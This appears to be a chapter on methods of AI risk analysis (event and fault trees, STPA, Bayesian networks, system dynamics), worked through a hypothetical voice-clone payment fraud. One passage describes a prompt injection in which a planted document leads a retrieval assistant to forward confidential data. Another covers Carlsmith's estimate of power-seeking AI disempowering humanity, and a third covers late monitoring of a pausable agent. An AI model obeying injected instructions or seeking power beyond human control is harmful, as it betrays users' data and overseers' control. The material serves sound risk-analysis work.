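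In the fraud case, the enabling capability is voice cloning, the threat source is the criminal group, and the environment is a country where clerks take payment instructions by phone. This split lists the actor separately, whereas under the four determinants the fraudster is part of the hazard. It suits a developer who is deciding whether to release a model and needs to consider who would misuse it. For risks of deception by an AI system, the threat source can be the system itself.

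E-T-C is less useful to a banking regulator, because "environment" combines exposure, vulnerability and existing safeguards, and the regulator would treat each differently. It also fits poorly when there is no attacker. If firms' use of software slowly lowered pay in an occupation, an analyst would struggle to name a threat source, but could still ask which workers were affected, which could retrain and what governments were doing about it.

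The standards bodies' term "risk source" covers more than hazards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the International Organization for Standardization defines it as an element that "alone or in combination" can give rise to risk. The voice tool fits this definition, and the missing call-back rule arguably does too. The term is useful for listing everything that might matter, but the analyst still has to sort the list before choosing a remedy. According to the same paper, many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and examine a model's setting less systematically. A company that had to fill in the "environment" part of E-T-C, or the exposure and vulnerability headings, would notice this gap.

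### The drivers of the phone fraud

The regulator's analysts now list the main drivers of losses to callers who impersonate an executive. In this hypothetical country, some banks already hold a first payment to a new account for a day, but no rule requires them to phone the firm.

| Determinant | Driver | Effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Voice cloning is cheap | Small groups can imitate many executives | Makers of the tools, in part |
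| Exposure | Firms approve payments by phone | Callers can reach the person who releases the money | Firms |
| Exposure | Executives' speeches are online | Callers have recordings to copy | Firms, in part |
| Vulnerability | There is no call-back rule | A clerk's mistake can go through unchecked | Regulator and banks |
| Vulnerability | Clerks fear questioning a director | Fewer of them challenge an odd request | Firms |
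| Response | Some banks delay first payments | Firms have time to notice a theft, but honest suppliers also wait | Banks |

The first, second, fourth and last rows would make a category 1 assessment. The other two make it more realistic and let analysts look for drivers that depend on each other. Cheap voice cloning matters most where clerks treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. A one-day payment delay does little if nobody checks the payment during that day, and a call-back is easier to arrange if the bank has a day to reach someone. The two measures may therefore prevent more theft together than studying each alone would suggest.

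The delay also has drawbacks. A small supplier may need the money that afternoon, and a firm may lose a shipment that it had to pay for at once. Customers may press their banks for exemptions, and fraudsters could then look for firms that have them. The analysts need to record these drawbacks alongside the thefts prevented, because otherwise the longest delay will always look best.

The last column shows what the regulator can influence. The regulator can do little about the price of software that criminals download from abroad, but it can require a call-back.

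### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count one driver twice. Novelli and colleagues list the lack of suitable control bodies under vulnerability and institutional safeguards under response, so an analyst could enter one missing safeguard under both. If a call-back rule would prevent half of the thefts, analysts who halve the losses once for lower vulnerability and again for the new response will wrongly conclude that the rule prevents three-quarters. They can avoid this by deleting "no call-back rule" from the table when they add the rule as a response.

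The heading an analyst puts a driver under can change the risk grade, even if the driver appears only once. For example, Novelli and colleagues' matrix grades a scenario with serious harm and a likelihood below 20 per cent as minimal. If the analyst treats a missing safeguard as a vulnerability and raises severity by one step, the grade becomes limited, but if they treat it as a weak response and raise likelihood by one step, it becomes high.

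Leaving out responses can make a risk estimate too high or too low. Simpson and colleagues note that several studies project the risk from future heat using people's exposure, without considering their vulnerability or responses. These studies may overestimate deaths if cities open cooling centres, and will miss any harm that such measures cause. Estimates from past records can instead count responses twice. Last year's fraud losses already reflect the delays that banks imposed that year, so analysts who subtract the effect of those delays again will set the figure too low.

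Analysts also go wrong when they treat vulnerability as a fixed trait of a group. Zanotti and colleagues give priority to protecting older people and children, but question whether these familiar categories are enough for AI. In Novelli and colleagues' example, judges are vulnerable despite their education and power because they may not understand a prediction. A young payments clerk in her first week may be easier to deceive than a colleague near retirement who knows how the director talks.

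A trait often matters because of conditions that people can change. Simpson and colleagues point out that low-income workers often work outdoors, live in badly ventilated homes and lose relatively more when they miss a day's work, all of which make heat more dangerous to them. A city can improve the ventilation without first ending poverty. Group traits are still a useful rough guide to where to look, especially when analysts lack better data. But an entry such as "clerks over 60" gives a firm little to act on, whereas "clerks who may release a payment alone" suggests requiring a second signature.

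## Tracing the steps from source to harm

The table of drivers explains why clerks are easy to fool, but not which steps must happen, and in what order, before a firm loses money. Analysts work that out with diagrams and checklists, most of which engineers first developed for machinery. The regulator's analysts start with the first scenario on their list, in which an organised group imitates a director's voice on a live call to a payments clerk at a medium-sized firm. All the figures for this scenario are hypothetical and separate from the $10 million used earlier to illustrate a partial list.

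### Event trees

An event tree starts from one trigger and branches wherever things can go more than one way. Here the trigger is the phone call, and the callers have no AI:

- A group phones a firm.
  - The caller does not reach a clerk who can pay (0.4). The firm loses nothing.
  - The caller reaches such a clerk (0.6).
    - She refuses (0.8). The firm loses nothing.
    - She orders the payment (0.2).
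      - The bank or the firm stops it (0.75). The firm keeps its money.
      - Nobody stops it in time (0.25). The firm loses the money.

Each probability applies only if everything above it on the branch has happened. The 0.2, for instance, is the chance that the clerk orders the payment once the caller has reached her. Multiplying along the bottom branch gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.03, so 3 calls in 100 end in a theft. The other endings have probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.09. All four add up to 1, as they must if the tree includes every ending exactly once.

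The tree also shows where the calls fail. Out of 100 calls, 12 persuade a clerk to order the payment, and the bank or the firm then stops 9 of those 12. Records of completed thefts would not show how many thefts that last defence prevents.

A tree of this kind has no loops, so if a caller is refused and phones the clerk's colleague the next day, the analysts have to treat that as a new call or draw another branch.

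### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. Analysts ask what must have happened immediately before it, and repeat the question until they reach events whose likelihood they can estimate. They join the events with gates. An AND gate means the event above it requires all the events below it, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

- A firm loses money to an impersonator. AND:
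  - The caller reaches a clerk who can pay (0.6).
  - The clerk orders the payment (0.2). OR:
    - She takes the voice for the director's (0.15).
    - She has doubts but is afraid to refuse (0.05).
  - Nobody stops the payment (0.25). AND:
    - The bank lets it through (0.5).
    - The firm notices too late (0.5).

At an AND gate, the analysts multiply the probabilities, again taking each one on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. At an OR gate, they can add the probabilities if the events cannot both happen on the same call. Otherwise, adding counts the overlap twice. For example, two independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each have a combined probability of 0.19, not 0.2. The fault tree and the event tree describe the same calls, so both give 0.03.

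A fault tree is most useful for finding minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree has two, which differ only in why the clerk pays. Software that detects cloned voices would do little to stop a clerk who already has doubts but pays out of fear. Both combinations include the bank's failure to stop the payment, so a safeguard at that point works against either.

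Fault trees suit machinery particularly well. An engineer can list the generators, transformers and breakers in a power grid, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts in this way. An AI system may also fail along a route that the fault tree omits, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while it runs.

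This objection matters most when the AI system itself takes the steps. In the phone fraud, software supplies a voice and some research, while people make the decisions that the tree describes, so the tree still fits. Its numbers may soon be out of date, though.

### Barriers, parts and instructions

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a critical event in the middle, the point at which people lose control of the hazard. In the fraud case, the analysts might choose the moment when the clerk orders the payment:

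causes → barriers that prevent → the clerk orders the payment → barriers that limit → consequences

The causes on the left are a convincing voice and the clerk's fear of the director. A code word or a second signature could block them. The consequences on the right are the theft and the firm's inability to pay its suppliers, and the barriers there include the one-day hold and the call-back. The diagram makes it easy to see that firms control the barriers on the left and banks control most of those on the right.

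A row of barriers can look safer than it is, because readers tend to assume that each one works separately. Suppose the bank's call-back goes to the clerk whom the caller has just fooled, because that clerk's number is the one on file. The clerk will confirm the payment, so one deception defeats a barrier on each side.

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts list the ways each component of a machine, or each step of a procedure, could fail. For each failure, they record the cause, the effect and the chance that someone would notice in time. Many teams then score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores, though multiplying is as doubtful here as it is for hazard and exposure.

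Applying the method to the call-back reveals several weaknesses. Bank staff might ring the number on the payment request instead of the one on file, and so speak to the fraudster. They might get no answer and release the money anyway because the customer is in a hurry. Analysts can find such faults before the rule takes effect, but they usually consider one failure at a time and can miss harms that occur while every part is working.

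System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers that gap. Its users look for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts. They first state the losses they want to prevent. Then they draw who controls what, and what information comes back to each controller. In the fraud case, the director instructs the clerk, the clerk instructs the bank, and the bank operates the payment system. For every instruction, the analysts ask whether it could lead to a loss in any of these ways:

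- Somebody fails to give it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, they ask why a sensible person or a working machine might act in that way.

The clerk's order to pay is unsafe when the caller is not the director, even though nothing has failed. The phone works, the clerk follows the firm's rules, and the bank carries out an order from a genuine customer. The problem is that the clerk has no second source of information about who is calling. It would also be unsafe for the bank to stop its one-day hold too soon because a customer complained.

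The same questions apply to an AI agent that its developer can pause. If the monitoring screen shows each action only after the agent has completed it, the order to pause may always come too late, even though the pause button works. STPA does not produce probabilities, so analysts who need to know the size of a risk have to combine it with another method.

| Method | Starts from | Assumes | Use it to |
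|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | One trigger | Events follow a known order, and each can go only a few ways | Estimate how often a trigger leads to each outcome |
| Fault tree | One harm | Analysts can name the causes and say how they combine | Find combinations that are enough for the harm, and compare safeguards |
| Bow-tie | The loss of control | Barriers work separately and stay in good order | Show which safeguards exist and who maintains them |
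| Failure mode analysis | Each part or step | Harm begins with a single failure | Test a procedure or a design before use |
| STPA | Who controls what | Analysts can describe the instructions and the information behind them | Find harms in which nothing breaks |

### Tracing in both directions

The two trees give analysts the forward and backward traces that Wisakanto and colleagues ask for, and each trace can help correct the other. A forward trace can come to include steps that nobody would take, which analysts can correct by starting from a real harm. A backward trace may stop at the causes of past cases, and starting from a new capability can reveal a cause that has no precedent. If the two traces don't meet, the analysts have either missed a step or found a capability that does not lead to that harm.

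The worked example is an AI assistant that looks up documents in a company's files before it answers. The source of the risk is the assistant's ability to take in documents from outside. An attacker writes a document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the files. When an employee asks a routine question weeks later, the assistant retrieves the document and follows its instructions to forward confidential data. An analyst could trace these steps forward from the attacker, or work backward from the leaked data by asking what sent it, what the assistant had read beforehand, and who was able to add that document to the files.

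The assistant's retrieval of the document carries the harm from one step to the next. Wisakanto and colleagues call such mechanisms propagation operators and list 26 of them in seven categories. "Correlation" is harm that appears only when many people or copies of a system act alike, so tests on a single copy will not reveal it. If every bank bought the same software for checking voices, a cloned voice that got past it at one bank would get past it at all of them. "Accrual" means that an event that is unlikely in any one week becomes likely over a longer period. "Entrainment" is pressure or habit that keeps people using a system. For example, firms might grow so used to approving payments by voice that they abandon the written procedure.

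Assessors apply each operator on the list to a pathway they already have, which may produce a variant they hadn't considered. Where they can, they estimate the variant's effect with a model of, say, a network or an economy. This is seldom possible for effects on society, so most assessors rely on structured judgment and comparisons with past events. They have to record which approach they used and what evidence they had.

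The operators work better as prompts than as parts of a calculation, since none of them comes with a number. The list mixes ways a harm can begin, such as targeted misuse, with end results, such as effects on the economy. Some operators also overlap. The table of operators defines "accumulation" as small harms adding up to a major one, but Wisakanto and colleagues use "accrual" for much the same thing in their example of biased medical diagnoses. Two teams could therefore describe the same pathway with different operators, which would make their results harder to compare.

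### When to stop splitting a step

Analysts can always split a step further. "The clerk orders the payment" could become five steps, from recognising the voice to typing in the account number. Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model includes every way in which AI could affect it. They avoid a split in these cases:

- The result of the new step would send the attack down a different path. If a caller whom one clerk refuses tries her manager, that call belongs in a model of its own.
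- The step would help the attacker but is not necessary. Office noise in the background makes a call more convincing, but thefts succeed without it.
- An earlier step already covers the same obstacle. If "reaches a clerk who can pay" includes getting past the switchboard, a separate step for the switchboard would count it twice.
- Choosing the smaller steps would introduce more error than estimating the whole, which usually happens when data exist on the result but not on how it comes about.

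The last rule applies to the fault tree above. If banks' records show that a quarter of these payments go through, the analysts should not split that step, because the recorded figure is better than the product of two guesses about the bank and the firm.

Dividing an attack into narrower steps gives experts fewer things to keep in mind as they consider each one. It also lets analysts see which step holds attackers back, and so where a safeguard or more research would be most useful. Benchmarks usually test narrow abilities, so it is easier to match one to a narrow step than to a whole attack.

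Murray and colleagues, however, describe a loss of accuracy from splitting a pathway into steps. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on the outcomes of past attempts, including those that used routes she could not list. A model that names particular routes omits the others. Experts may also picture different events. One may estimate the chance that a fraudster reaches a clerk by imagining a hurried call at the end of the day, while another estimates the chance that the clerk believes the story by imagining a week of friendly calls. Multiplying their estimates does not give the probability of either fraud. More steps also take more of the experts' time.

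At the coarse end, Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate a calculation with only three factors: the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. Assessors then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, the highest of which runs from 1 in 10 to even odds. Like the severity levels, these bands are good for sorting scenarios but too wide for comparing safeguards.

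### The phone fraud in numbers

To estimate a year's losses, the analysts need the number of calls and the size of a typical theft, as well as the chance that one call succeeds. Murray and colleagues calculate the risk of misuse from four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They count attackers and attempts separately because AI can increase each for a different reason. It may attract people who previously lacked the skill and let existing criminals work faster.

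| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Calls per group per year | 50 | 200 | × 4 |
| Caller reaches a clerk who can pay | 0.6 | 0.8 | × 1.33 |
| Clerk orders the payment | 0.2 | 0.35 | × 1.75 |
| Nobody stops the payment | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| Loss per theft, after recoveries | $40,000 | $40,000 | none |

Without AI: 200 × 50 × (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25) × $40,000 = $12 million a year

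With AI: 300 × 200 × (0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25) × $40,000 = $168 million a year

The analysts assume that software helps the groups find out who approves payments at a firm, which raises the first probability, and that a cloned voice raises the second. They do not change the third because the bank's checks do not depend on how the caller sounds. They estimate each step for an average firm, a simplification that is safe only if the firms that are easy to reach are no easier than others to fool.

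Expected losses rise 14-fold, the product of 1.5 for the extra groups, 4 for the extra attempts and 2.33 for the higher success rate. The number of calls matters more than the quality of the voice. The extra calls alone would raise losses to $72 million, while the higher success rate alone would raise them to $28 million.

Separately, those two changes would add $60 million and $16 million to the baseline, a total of $76 million, but together they add $156 million. The other $80 million comes from the extra calls also being more likely to succeed. The analysts can therefore report the factors, but they cannot say how many dollars are due to better voices without deciding which change to count first.

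The calculation also helps estimate the value of the call-back rule. If the rule lowered the last probability from 0.25 to 0.1, it would save $7.2 million a year in a world without AI and $100.8 million in a world with it. The rule would be 14 times as valuable with AI, even though AI does not affect that step.

### A chain of six premises

Analysts have also multiplied the probabilities of successive steps to estimate a risk with no past cases. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the argument that people will build power-seeking AI systems and then lose control of them. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The systems he considered can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power,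 such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
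| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure, so a reader can dispute them one at a time. He gave the second premise a 20 per cent chance of being false because collections of specialised systems that don't make plans of this kind might do most tasks. He gave the third 40 per cent partly because he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems before release. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the defeat of everyone on Earth.

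He called the resulting 5 per cent unstable. Using low and high probabilities for every premise gave him a range of about 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note of the change gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

The main objection to such calculations is the "multiple stage fallacy", a name given by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People hesitate to put a probability near 100 per cent on anything, so splitting a claim into enough stages can make almost any claim look unlikely. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay on another writer's five-stage estimate, shows that five stages at 90 per cent each multiply to only 59 per cent, and five at 80 per cent each to about 33 per cent.

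Carlsmith anticipated the objection and accepted part of it. He agreed that people may rate the later premises too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. The catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built such a system out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He therefore treated the product of his estimates as a lower bound for this type of catastrophe and suggested adding a percentage point or two. But he replied that a short argument can hide conditions that must all be met, that a possible bias in one method does not make another method better, and that some events do require many things to happen.

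Multiplying the probabilities is valid for any number of steps, because the chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. The objection has to be about the numbers people put in, or premises that are not really necessary.

Small errors in the individual estimates can greatly change their product. If Carlsmith's first five figures were each 10 percentage points too low, the correct product would be 12 per cent. If each were 10 points too high, it would be 1.8 per cent. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of a premise is 40 or 50 per cent, so a small but consistent bias could more than double the product, or cut it by almost two-thirds, without any single estimate looking unreasonable.

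To test whether the number of premises had affected his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. If the objection were right, the shorter argument should have produced a higher total, but it produced 4.6 per cent, slightly below the original. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent and admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

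In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the same three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent. Their product is 77 per cent, which he thought was probably still too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the multiple stage fallacy. Both men used the same number of steps, so the length of the chain cannot explain why one answer is 17 times the other.

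The method used to break down the rise in fraud losses can also be applied to this disagreement. Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's that the systems will be feasible, 2.7 times that safe ones will be much harder to build, and 4.75 times that deployed unsafe ones would end human control. The last premise accounts for more of the gap than either of the others, so evidence about how well people could contain such systems would do more to resolve the disagreement than further argument about the number of stages.

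Analysts could better test the objection by asking one group of people to estimate the probability of the whole claim and another to estimate the probabilities of its premises, with neither group seeing the other's figures. For phone fraud, they could check both answers against the banks' records, but if the claim is about a catastrophe that has never happened, they could learn only how much the answer depends on how they ask the question.

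## Handling drivers and risks that affect one another

The estimate of $168 million a year for phone fraud is based on the assumption that the clerk's decision and the bank's checks are unrelated, and that fraud is unrelated to the firm's other risks. In practice, a firm whose clerks are easily fooled may also monitor its account poorly, and a thief who has read the firm's email will make a more convincing call. Two events are dependent if learning that one has happened changes the probability of the other. Analysts who ignore dependence can get the total wrong and choose the wrong remedy.

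### How risks interact

Simpson and colleagues reserve the most complex of their three categories for separate risks that affect one another, and they distinguish compound, cascading and aggregate risks.

One risk can make another worse, and sometimes the effect runs both ways. For example, criminals who use AI to break into a firm's email can read its invoices, which makes a fake call in the director's voice more convincing. That call may then get them a password to more of the firm's systems.

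In a cascade, one risk sets off others. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of AI software that runs a wastewater plant. If the software malfunctions, the plant could discharge untreated sewage, which could harm human health and marine life. The damage could spread much further if AI also controlled the water that cools data centres running other AI systems.

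Risks aggregate when they occur together without affecting each other, as when a wildfire and an earthquake strike the same region. Similarly, a bank's chatbot might give thousands of customers bad advice in the same month as an independent wave of cloned-voice fraud, and the same staff would have to deal with both.

A shared cause is easy to mistake for aggregation. From 2015 to 2018, Cape Town had a drought so severe that the city of four million people might have run out of water. Simpson and colleagues describe how wealthy households invested in private supplies, which threatened the city's income from water bills when it also stood to lose tourists. As the city's budget came under strain, expensive remedies such as desalination became politically riskier. No planning scenario written before the drought had combined these risks.

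Simpson and colleagues say that the two losses of income "aggregated", a word they otherwise use for independent risks. But the drought caused both losses, so a planner who treated them as independent would have thought them unlikely to happen in the same year.

AI systems often share a cause of failure because many companies build products on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt. Kolt and colleagues warn that a minor defect in such a model can reappear in every product built on it. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1 per cent chance this year that a cloned voice will defeat its voice check. If the banks use unrelated software, the chance that all ten checks fail is 1 in 100 billion billion. If they all use the same software, and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an analyst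 who looks only at the average will miss the difference.

Safeguards can also share a cause of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider preventing a catastrophe separately from recovering from one, but they note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. If so, multiplying the chance that prevention fails by the chance that recovery fails would underestimate the chance that both fail.

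In a feedback loop, an effect influences its own cause. Kolt and colleagues describe algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, which changes the prices the algorithms use to make their next predictions. Text written by AI models also ends up on the web and in the training data of later models, so errors could build up from one generation to the next. Such a loop isn't always harmful. Kolt and colleagues point out that training on AI-generated data can make models worse in some circumstances, but was central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

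### The cost of assuming independence

The regulator's analysts had estimated that, with AI, there is a 0.35 probability that a clerk whom a caller reaches orders the payment, and a 0.25 probability that nobody stops it. Suppose those figures are averages over two kinds of firm. The numbers are again invented.

| | Careless firms | Careful firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 20% | 80% | 100% |
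| Clerk orders the payment | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Nobody stops the payment | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Both happen | 0.6375 | 0.025 | 0.1475 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.0875, but the true chance that both happen is 0.1475:

0.2 × (0.75 × 0.85) + 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.10) = 0.1475

With the same 60,000 calls, 0.8 chance of reaching a clerk and $40,000 per theft, the expected loss is $283 million a year instead of $168 million, even though every average in the original calculation was correct.

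The analysts made their mistake in the last step. They used 0.25, the chance that an ordered payment goes through at a firm picked at random, instead of the chance at a firm whose clerk has ordered one, which is 0.1475 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.42. Careless firms are 20 per cent of all firms but 43 per cent of those whose clerks order the payment, because most clerks at careful firms have already refused. The analysts would have avoided the mistake by taking the figure from banks' records of payments that deceived clerks had ordered, since those records already contain the right mix of firms. An expert who pictures a typical firm is likely to make the same mistake.

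The error also affects the choice of remedy. Suppose only the careful firms adopt a call-back rule, and it cuts their chance of letting a fraudulent payment through from 0.10 to 0.02. The loss falls only to about $252 million, a saving of 11 per cent, whereas an analyst working from the averages would have expected 26 per cent. If only the careless firms adopted the rule and also cut their chance to a fifth, from 0.85 to 0.17, the loss would fall to about $87 million. Because a voluntary rule is likely to appeal most to firms that already take care, the regulator has a reason to make it compulsory, which an analyst working from the averages would miss.

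Dependence between estimates also makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose next year's voice tools are equally likely to be weak or strong. With weak tools, callers reach a clerk with probability 0.7 and persuade her with probability 0.2. With strong tools, the figures are 0.9 and 0.5. The chance that both probabilities take their higher value is then 1 in 2, but analysts who vary them separately would put it at 1 in 4.

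In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues expect this pattern in AI risks because capabilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But they report that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

### Bayesian networks

Analysts can include the two kinds of firm in their calculation by drawing a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Each node has a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. The network for the fraud has three nodes:

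clerk orders the payment ← type of firm → nobody stops the payment

The analysts need only five numbers to fill in the tables: the share of careless firms, and the probability of each step for each type of firm. No arrow joins the two steps, because within either type of firm the clerk's mistake doesn't make anyone else less watchful. The steps are related only through the type of firm, so once the analysts know the type, they can multiply the two steps' probabilities.

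The network also lets them reason from effects back to causes. Before any call, a firm has a 20 per cent chance of being careless. That chance rises to 43 per cent if its clerk orders a fraudulent payment, and to 86 per cent if the money leaves the account. A regulator with few inspectors could therefore start with last year's victims. If a victim has changed nothing since the theft, the next call that reaches a clerk there has about a 55 per cent chance of success, compared with 15 per cent at a firm the regulator knows nothing about.

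The analysts can revise the tables as evidence arrives. One method is to treat an expert's opinion as if it came from a number of cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert thinks that 10 per cent of fraudulent payments get through at careful firms, and the analysts give her view the weight of 50 cases, 5 of which got through. Banks then report 150 real cases, in which 30 payments got through. The new estimate is (5 + 30) ÷ (50 + 150), or 17.5 per cent. Her opinion counts for less as more cases arrive.

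### A network for cyber risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the workshop paper, proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable. It reviews the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and finds that most are yes-or-no tests of capability, with undefined terms such as "meaningful" or "significant". A network would instead give a probability for each level of risk, for example low, medium, high and intolerable.

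Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope with, or that shifts the threat rapidly or dramatically. They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise. Their contribution is the procedure for turning such a statement into measurable variables, which they illustrate with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain money or information. One variable is the increase in phishing due to AI, which has four possible states and may depend on how available AI tools are to attackers and how well defenders detect phishing. In their example network, nodes for AI's command of language and for email filtering both influence the final outcome, whether an employee opens a malicious email.

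Evidence on both attack and defence can inform such a network. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system. Messages from human experts did about as well, while 12 per cent of recipients clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. A network could combine these results to show how much of the danger remains after filtering. An analyst who considered only the click rates would conclude that AI had made phishing far more dangerous.

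Jackson and colleagues use the example only as an illustration, not to estimate how close any model is to the threshold, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for converting test results into probabilities. They built small trial networks and found plenty of information in published reports, but extracting and combining it would take a lot of work. Some of the information may be biased, since security companies can gain by exaggerating the threats their products address.

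There is no record of intolerable AI risks to check the network's output against, so Jackson and colleagues suggest indirect tests. One is to check whether the output matches the results of exercises in which testers attack a system. Another is to give the network only the data available before a known attack and see whether it would have predicted that attack. Even an accurate network would not settle how high the probability of "intolerable" should be before a developer has to act. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society.

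A standard network also cannot represent a feedback loop directly, because its arrows may never lead back to where they started, as Jackson and colleagues explain in the workshop paper. Modellers can get round this by copying each variable for every month, so that January's thefts can influence February's calls, but each copy adds to the number of estimates they need.

The other problem is the size of the probability tables. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and with ten causes it needs 1,024. If each cause has four states, five causes are enough to reach 1,024. Each table grows with the number of direct causes its node has, so a large network can still be manageable if each variable has only a few. Twenty yes-or-no variables with at most two causes each need no more than 80 probabilities, whereas a table of every possible combination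 would have more than a million entries.

### Maps of linked risks

An organisation that faces many risks may want to know which ones interact before it models any of them. A common tool is a pairwise matrix, which lists the same risks along the rows and the columns. In each cell, an assessor records how the risk in the row affects the risk in the column. A small matrix for firms might look like this:

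| Effect of the row on the column | Email break-ins | Voice fraud | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email break-ins** | – | Strong: stolen invoices make calls more convincing | Weak |
| **Voice fraud** | Medium: callers obtain passwords | – | Strong: banks hold more payments |
| **Late payments** | None | Medium: clerks get used to urgent requests | – |

A risk's row shows what it can set off, and its column shows what can make it worse. In this matrix, late payments increase the risk of fraud because they make a fraudster's urgent call sound normal.

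The work of comparing pairs grows quickly as the list gets longer. With *n* items there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 5 parameters have 10 pairs, 10 parameters have 45, and 24 risks have 276. Each pair needs two judgments, because the effect of fraud on break-ins differs from the effect of break-ins on fraud. For 24 risks that makes 552 judgments, or 46 hours of work at five minutes each. A matrix of pairs can still miss a harm that occurs only when three risks coincide.

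The best-known map of connections between global risks comes with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts from academia, business, government and other fields. According to IT-Online, respondents chose inequality as the most interconnected risk for the second year running, followed by an economic downturn. The survey ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, so the list has at least 30 risks, which form at least 435 pairs.

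The map shows what respondents believe is connected. It doesn't measure how much a rise in inequality would raise the probability of, say, civil unrest, so it can't supply the probabilities a Bayesian network needs. A broad term such as "inequality" may also have more links than a narrow one because it covers more issues. Analysts can still use such a map to choose which connections to investigate.

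### Loops and simulations

A causal loop diagram represents feedback. Its arrows carry a plus sign if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Here are two loops for the fraud:

- thefts → (+) criminals' income → (+) calls → (+) thefts
- thefts → (+) payments that banks want to check → (+) queues → (−) share of payments that they do check → (−) thefts

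A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, reinforces a change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. Both of these loops are reinforcing. In the second, more thefts lead to longer queues, hurried staff skip more of the checks meant to prevent theft, and thefts rise again. If thefts also make clerks more cautious, the diagram needs a counteracting loop, but it can't show which loop is strongest.

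Modellers can answer that question with system dynamics, which adds quantities and equations to the diagram. They represent anything that accumulates, such as the number of criminal groups, as a stock, and the rates at which it grows and shrinks as flows. Suppose 300 groups are active, and each month new groups add 6 per cent to the total while 4 per cent of groups give up. After a year there are about 380 groups. If a call-back rule makes the fraud less profitable, so that new groups add only 3 per cent a month, there are about 266, which is 30 per cent fewer than without the rule. This reduction is in addition to the payments the rule blocks. The earlier calculation left it out because it held the number of groups at 300.

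System dynamics usually works with totals and averages, so it can hide differences between firms. In an agent-based simulation, the modeller creates many separate actors, gives each one rules, and lets them interact. A simulation of the fraud could contain thousands of firms and several hundred groups that sell each other lists of firms that have paid before. Calls would then concentrate on careless firms, and their success rate would rise even though no firm had become more careless. The workshop paper mentions this approach as one way to represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

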